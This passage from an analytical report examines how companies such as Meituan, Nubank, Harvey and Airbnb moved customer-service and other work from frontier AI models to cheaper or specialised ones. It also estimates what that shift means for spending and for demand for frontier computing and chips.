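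The results show that a small model can do useful service work if another model catches many of its doubtful actions and staff are available to take over. They don't show whether a frontier model with the same critic and staff would have saved more time.

### How the tests differ

| Company | New model | Specialised training | Live comparison | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meituan | 31 billion parameters | Yes | GPT-5.4 | Customer ratings |
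| Intercom | Hundreds of billions | Yes | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Resolution rate |
| Nubank | 122 billion, 10 billion active | None reported | GPT-5.2 | Self-service rate |
| T-Tech | 7 billion | Yes | Staff and a scripted chatbot | Staff time |

A fair live comparison assigns customers to the two systems at random and runs both at the same time, so that a holiday or a shortage of couriers affects them equally. Meituan, Nubank and T-Tech describe their tests as A/B tests, which normally work this way, although neither Meituan nor Nubank explains how it assigned customers. Intercom has published too little to show whether its comparison worked this way.

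An agent can also raise its self-service rate by making it harder to reach a person, while satisfaction ratings come only from customers who choose to give them. Staff time can fall because the agent solves more problems or because more customers give up. Meituan and Nubank tracked what customers thought, and T-Tech had staff mark the outcomes, so their results are more convincing than Intercom's resolution rate alone. A company could also check how many customers return with the same problem, which T-Tech monitors as a safeguard.

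Every company chose its own baseline. Meituan and Nubank compared the new model with the one they already used, which helps decide whether to switch. However, Meituan's baseline, GPT-5.4, was at least six months old when the final version of Meituan's model went live. Nubank's baseline, GPT-5.2, dates from 2025, and OpenAI had released several newer models by the time Nubank published its result in November 2026. Intercom chose more current rivals, although Claude Opus 4.6 was already available when it published its comparison with Opus 4.5. Matching an older model is enough to justify replacing it, but a newer general model might have been a better choice than either.

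### When a company changes its policies

A specialised model can learn a company's policy so well that it keeps following the old version after the policy changes. Meituan tries to prevent this by putting the current policy in the model's input and training on mistakes made under several versions of the policy, each judged by the version in force at the time.

Suppose the time limit for refunds falls from 24 hours to 12, and the training data contains an old case and a new one, each with a request made after 18 hours. The correct response is a refund in the old case, which includes the 24-hour policy, and a refusal in the new case, which includes the 12-hour policy. The model can get both right only by reading the policy it has been given, as it will have to do when the limit changes again.

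Jiang and colleagues haven't tested how well this works. They generate each set of simulated cases from the latest policy, so they don't know whether a model would still follow an older policy correctly. They also haven't measured how well a model follows policy changes made after its training. Meituan released a new version of the model every one to four weeks during the experiment and relied on the existing model to follow any new instructions between releases.

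T-Tech's model learns procedures from what staff do, so when a procedure changes, some of its training examples become wrong. Software checks the records every day for unfamiliar parts of the screen, and the company watches for a drop in quality on each topic. If there is a problem, the system goes back to making suggestions on that topic instead of acting alone. Staff then do the work while T-Tech collects new examples, retrains the model and its critic, and resets the score the critic requires. Introducing a new procedure takes about two weeks. Rare topics may never produce enough examples, so the model only makes suggestions on those.

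Nubank's set-up makes policy changes simpler. According to Gupta and colleagues, the bank writes its procedures as step-by-step instructions, separate from its reply templates and tool descriptions, so staff can change one without rewriting the others. Nubank does not report fine-tuning Qwen on its procedures, so a policy change should require new instructions and a test but no retraining. A company whose policies change often may save more from these simpler updates than from the extra accuracy of a specialised model.

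## What spending and usage show about demand for frontier compute

When Meituan and Nubank switched to open-weight models, OpenAI lost the work. Such losses don't show that frontier models are losing work overall, because companies also keep finding new work for AI. The total depends on three quantities:

frontier compute = V × s × c

Suppose the number of tasks people give to AI models triples while the share that frontier models handle falls from 100% to 40%. Frontier models then handle 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 times as many tasks as before, so if the average computation they spend on a task stays the same, the total computation they use rises by 20%.

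In practice c changes too. If frontier models use twice as much computation per task, total frontier computation rises by 140%, and if they use half as much, it falls by 40%. Spending can also move in the opposite direction from computation. If the price of a frontier task halves in the original example, customers spend 40% less on frontier models while using 20% more computation.

Demand for chips is a separate matter because cheaper models also need them. The table starts from 100 units of frontier compute and assumes that a cheaper model uses a tenth as much compute per task.

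| Change | Frontier models | Cheaper models | All chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Frontier share falls to 40%, volume steady | 40 | 6 | 46 |
| Frontier share falls to 40%, volume triples | 120 | 18 | 138 |
| Frontier share falls to zero, volume triples | 0 | 30 | 30 |

If all the work now done by frontier models moved to cheaper models, total chip use would still grow as long as the volume of work rose more than tenfold. Demand for data-centre chips would grow less if some of the cheaper models ran on phones or laptops.

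### Companies that moved work in 2026

Many companies began looking for cheaper models because their use of expensive ones had grown so fast. PYMNTS's *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* (2026) summarises a June Financial Times report that attributed rising bills to agents, which use more computation than chatbots, and to laboratories' move from flat subscriptions to per-token pricing. Some companies responded by capping employees' use, which lowers V. Others switched to older, cheaper or open-weight models, which lowers s.

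In *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026), Bain & Company consultant Jue Wang said her clients' token costs had been doubling "almost every other month". If that continued for a year, costs would grow 64-fold. She gave the example of a company paying $200 a month for each of 20,000 developers, or $4 million a month in total.

In July, Fortune (2026) listed the price of a million output tokens as $50 for Anthropic's Fable, $15 for Kimi K3, $4.40 for GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $0.87 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The table shows what six companies did, based on Fortune, the House committees' report, and 凤凰网科技, which retells a Wall Street Journal article of 24 July.

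| Company | Cheaper model | Specialised training | Effect on frontier use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Qwen, for customer support | Yes | Not reported |
| Zoom | Llama | Yes | Still uses Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Harvey | GLM-5.2, for routine legal work | None reported | Sends hard tasks to Fable 5 |
| Coinbase | Kimi and GLM, for employees | None reported | Total AI spending halved |
| DoorDash | Kimi, for "lower-level" coding | None reported | Not reported |
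| Lindy | DeepSeek V4 | None reported | Reportedly dropped Anthropic |

The Lindy entry comes from an earlier article by Fortune (2026), which credits the Financial Times. Only Airbnb and Zoom are known to have trained their models further. The others chose cheaper general models, and Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are very large. Most of the widely reported switches in 2026 are therefore weak evidence for specialised models, and even weaker evidence for small ones.

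Some of it may be addition rather than substitution. The chief executive of Hex, which makes data-analysis software, said that about half its customers had added Kimi to their workflows within two weeks. Those customers may have kept their old models, and two weeks of use doesn't show that they rely on the new one.

### Harvey's arrangement

Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, gives everyday tasks to GLM-5.2. If GLM-5.2 rates a task as too hard for it, it calls Fable 5 to take over. Harvey's president, Gabe Pereyra, said the company was trying several such setups to cut costs while keeping or improving performance.

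At July's prices, GLM-5.2's output costs about 9% as much as Fable's. If both models write the same amount per task, and Harvey escalates a share e of its tasks, its output bill compared with using Fable for everything is

relative cost = 0.09 + e

The bill would fall by 81% if 10% of tasks were escalated to Fable, and by 31% if 60% were. The account of Harvey's arrangement doesn't include the escalation rate, so it's unclear how much of Harvey's work has moved away from Fable. If the rate is 30%, Harvey's use of Fable will return to its old level once its customers submit 3.3 times as many tasks.

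The rate also depends on how well GLM-5.2 judges which tasks to pass to Fable. In the terminal tests by Suvarna and colleagues, it was less overconfident than the small models but still overestimated its chances of success. Legal arguments have no automatic tests to reveal mistakes. If GLM-5.2 keeps tasks it should pass on, Harvey will use Fable less than the work requires.

### The House committees' report

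Airbnb is the best documented case because the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party asked the company for records and published the results in November. The committees' Republican chairs concluded that American companies adopt Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as capable as frontier models, and that no American open-weight model competes at the same price and performance.

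Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) adds that the summarising model is fine-tuned. Airbnb is therefore using specialised training at full scale, though the published details don't include the models' sizes. In an April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) quoted the company as saying it chose Qwen because it was "fast and cheap".

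Airbnb and DoorDash had paid Chinese developers nothing, because they download the models for free and pay only for computing. A survey of what companies spend on AI suppliers would therefore miss this use or count it as an ordinary cloud bill.

Other figures in the report are weaker evidence of demand than they seem. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models with computing and operating costs of at least $5,000 each, so the total could be as low as $125,000. Bot Mutiny also cites the committees' finding that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model repository over a year. But downloads don't measure use, since a company may download a model once and use it for millions of requests, while a researcher may download one and never run it.

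The committees were investigating a security risk and chose three companies already known to use Chinese models. They describe the cases as "illustrative, not exhaustive", so the report can't show how common such use is. But it gives reasons the savings might not last. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the chairs' 12 recommendations, which include barring Chinese models from federal contract work.

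DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Companies that can switch this easily can also return to a frontier model if prices or rules change.

### What buyers spend

Company payment records show a much smaller shift to open-weight models than headlines suggest. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the expense-management company Ramp, said business spending on these models was growing at a "marginal but meaningful" rate (Kulp, 2026, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*). He said this was too slow to threaten the frontier laboratories' dominance much, and that adoption jumps whenever a new Chinese model attracts attention. Ramp tracks payments, so its figures probably miss much of companies' use of models on their own or rented servers.

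In interviews, executives also described limited use of open-weight models. Scott Likens, PwC's global chief AI engineer, said the models were among clients' top three topics but that he didn't see them in use "at scale". The software company SmartBear was still testing whether they would save money. Smartsheet mostly used Anthropic and Amazon models and might later send simple tasks to open-weight ones. These few views from August are not a representative sample.

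Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI said the businesses most interested in open models are those in regulated industries, which want to keep their data in-house, and those that have moved past experiments and have enough traffic to care about the cost of each request. The second group also has the most data for specialised training. If Beltagy is right, the shift to open models should grow as more AI products mature, and it should be largest for high-volume, repetitive work such as customer service.

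Discounts make spending an even less reliable guide to usage. Pylon, which sells AI customer-service software, received about $1.6 million in free token credits from one AI supplier during the first seven months of 2026, and smaller amounts from two others. Those tokens require as much computing power as paid ones but don't appear in Pylon's spending.

### Tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use many companies' models through one account, publishes how many tokens each model handles. By June 2026, Chinese models were handling more tokens there than American ones, which they had not been at the start of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited by PYMNTS. In September, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash reached the top of OpenRouter's rankings after its use rose 172% in a week.

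These figures cover only tokens that pass through OpenRouter, not those that companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, use in ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions, or generate on their own servers. OpenRouter users can switch models with almost no effort, so they are probably quicker to try a cheap new release than a large company with a contract.

Token share also differs greatly from spending share. If developers bought equal numbers of output tokens from Fable and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at July's prices, 98% of the spending would go to Fable. Token counts don't measure computing power either, because a big model uses much more computation per token than a small one. The rankings are good evidence that developers use cheap models heavily, but they can't show that frontier use has fallen.

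### Falling prices and the rebound in use

If lower prices lead people to use much more AI, frontier developers may lose a share of the market without losing business. Economists call this a rebound, or the Jevons paradox when the extra use more than cancels the saving. In a simple model, use changes with price p as

use = k × p^(−ε)

where k is a constant and ε measures how strongly people respond to price. Spending is price times use, so a price cut raises spending only if ε is greater than 1. If the price halves and ε is 1.5, use rises 2.8-fold and spending rises 41%. If ε is 0.5, use rises 41% and spending falls 29%.

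Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, reports that the trading firm Citadel Securities told clients that falling token prices were increasing use and that total AI spending was rising. An ε above 1 would produce this pattern. But models also improved and companies gave more work to agents during the same period, so use would probably have risen at constant prices too. Mills also reports that Morgan Stanley expects Chinese competition to raise overall demand for computing by attracting customers who couldn't afford AI before. That forecast is about chips and could come true even if frontier models lost much of their work.

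How fast prices are falling depends on how researchers measure them. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year on average. OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a graduate-level science test for 30 cents a question in January 2025, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The five benchmarks in the full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), cover mathematics, science and games of skill, so the figure may not hold for coding or customer service.

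The cost of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by about 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Suppose a company trains a specialised model that matches a current frontier model at a tenth of the price. At these rates, a general model would offer the same performance at that price in six to 18 months, which might not be long enough for the company to recover the cost of training. The company could lower its price by retraining on a newer and cheaper base model, but it would have to pay for training again.

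*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses a different method and finds a much smaller decline. It combines 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers with benchmark scores.

| Measure of price | Change per year |
|---|---|
| The same model over time | down about 10% |
| Adjusted for quality | down about 52% |
| Per completed task | no longer falling |

The price per task stopped falling because reasoning models use more tokens, which offset the lower price per token. The quality-adjusted figure is uncertain, because removing benchmarks that models may have seen in training changed it by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of its size.

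The two studies probably disagree mainly because they follow different buyers. Roodman and Bye always pick the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, counting the cost of all the tokens it uses. Many real buyers stay with a familiar model or move to a stronger one that reasons for longer. A company gets the steep decline in cost only if its task stays the same and it keeps switching models. When customers pay for more reasoning, c rises, and the use of frontier compute can grow even if the number of tasks doesn't.

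### The laboratories' own cheap models

Companies that leave a flagship model often stay with the same supplier. Kaliaperumal compared GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.5, a much more expensive flagship released 11 weeks earlier. Luna beat GPT-5.5 on only 9 of 23 benchmarks, but on 7 of the 10 that tested agents and professional work. Its main weakness was finding information in long inputs, where it scored 41.3% to GPT-5.5's 81.5%.

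A customer who moves from GPT-5.5 to Luna still pays OpenAI, but the move reduces s because Luna isn't a frontier model. Whether OpenAI earns less depends on how much more the customer then uses. Luna also competes with specialised models, because customers don't have to train it and OpenAI replaces it with a better model at no cost to them.

Kaliaperumal also found that Terra, the middle model in the GPT-5.6 family, was never the best buy. For every Terra setting, either Luna or the top model, Sol, performed better at no extra cost or equally well for less. If this pattern holds for other families, buyers will mostly choose between a very cheap general model and a very capable one, which leaves less room for a specialist priced in between.

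Newer releases put more pressure on specialised models. Mills reports that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released in September, cost OpenAI's top business customers half as much as their predecessors. Anthropic says Opus 5.5, released the same day, costs about 40% less to run than Opus 5 and is at least as capable. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) that open models threaten the frontier laboratories less than they seem to, because frontier models are becoming "smarter and cheaper". Luna's results support his point about price, but they don't show that customers will keep buying the most capable models once a budget one is good enough.

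### Computing power

The laboratories' own spending is the strongest evidence that frontier use is still growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. These sums cover research and training as well as serving customers, and include cheap models as well as flagships. Even so, such growth would be hard to explain if customers were leaving in large numbers.

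Use inside OpenAI is growing faster still. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values OpenAI researchers' use at the prices customers pay. The researchers presumably don't pay those prices, so this shows how much AI some programmers would use if cost hardly mattered, and a company with a fixed budget will behave differently.

Chip sales are growing too. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Capacity to run agents has grown faster. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) finds that it grew nearly twice as much as raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's measure of agent capacity also accounts for chips' memory and the connections between chips. These matter because a chip has to keep reading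 the model's parameters from memory as it generates text.

If all of that capacity was in use and frontier models' share of it fell from 100% to 40% in the same year, they would still have used 84% more compute than before (4.6 × 0.4 = 1.84). But the capacity figures don't show which models the chips were running, and the same chips can run Kimi or Claude. Capacity also doesn't prove demand, since companies buy chips that they expect to use later.

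Future demand for chips depends heavily on which models people choose. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the hardware produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. If cheaper models take over most work, some of the chips will sit idle unless there is useful work for billions of agents.

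### Frontier models behind specialised ones

Specialised models also create some demand for the frontier models that teach and grade them. Teaching takes little computing power, but grading takes more as traffic grows. In the refund example, having a frontier model check every conversation takes a quarter of the work it did when it handled refunds itself. If cheaper service then quadrupled the number of refunds, frontier use would return to its original level. A company that checked only 10% of conversations would need the frontier model for just 2.5% of its original work, or 10% if refunds quadrupled.

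The open-weight base models may also depend on frontier models. In their foreword, the chairs say federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used false accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect answers from American frontier models. Bot Mutiny traces the finding to a September advisory by three US security agencies, which named six leading developers. If the finding is correct, some of the usage that frontier laboratories record comes from developers training competing models. Those developers collect the answers once per base model, and thousands of companies can then build on the result. If frontier developers stopped this, they would lose that usage but might slow the development of the open-weight models that take their other customers.

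Training base models also takes chips, as does further training as extensive as Cursor's. Smaller training jobs need far less computing power, but many specialised models together could still take a lot to train.

### Two views of future demand

One view is that models are becoming interchangeable. Barry McCardel, Hex's chief executive, says any laboratory might release a frontier-level model at any time, so his company wants to stay flexible. Marty Kausas, who runs Pylon, sees no customer loyalty. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less on several tests. It concluded that a company would struggle to hold an advantage based on a fixed level of ability and would have to keep improving its models or compete on other services.

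The strongest forecasts go well beyond this evidence. TechNews' *企業棄「最強」投「最省」，高達 80% 算力將轉向平價小模型* (2026) predicts in its headline that up to 80% of computing will move to cheap small models. If a small model uses a tenth as much computation per task as a frontier model, small models would have to do nearly 98% of all tasks to account for 80% of computing.

The opposing view is that difficult tasks will keep demand for frontier models growing. Tabarrok expects falling costs to protect the leading labs, and Kharazian sees little threat to them in Ramp's data so far. Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own staff, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Customers may pay for better models that can do such tasks, but work that no model can yet do creates no demand today.

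Prices also suggest that models are not yet interchangeable. In July, Fable's output cost 57 times as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, and few companies would pay that if they thought the two did the job equally well. Habit, existing contracts and concerns about Chinese developers could explain some of the difference. If the price gap shrinks while the capability gap stays the same, that would be good evidence that the models are becoming interchangeable.

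A task that needs a frontier model this year may need only a cheap one next year, so frontier demand grows only if companies find new hard tasks faster than old ones become easy. The two sides mostly disagree about whether they will. The laboratories could provide evidence by publishing how much computing power they use to serve flagship models, separately from training and from budget models. Rising flagship use would support the view that hard work sustains demand, while flat flagship use alongside growing total use would support the view that models are interchangeable.

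Companies that escalate some tasks from cheaper models to a frontier model could provide similar evidence. If Harvey sent 30% of its tasks to Fable one year and only 15% of similar tasks the next, cheaper models would be catching up. Harvey's total use of Fable would still grow if its customers submitted more than twice as many tasks.
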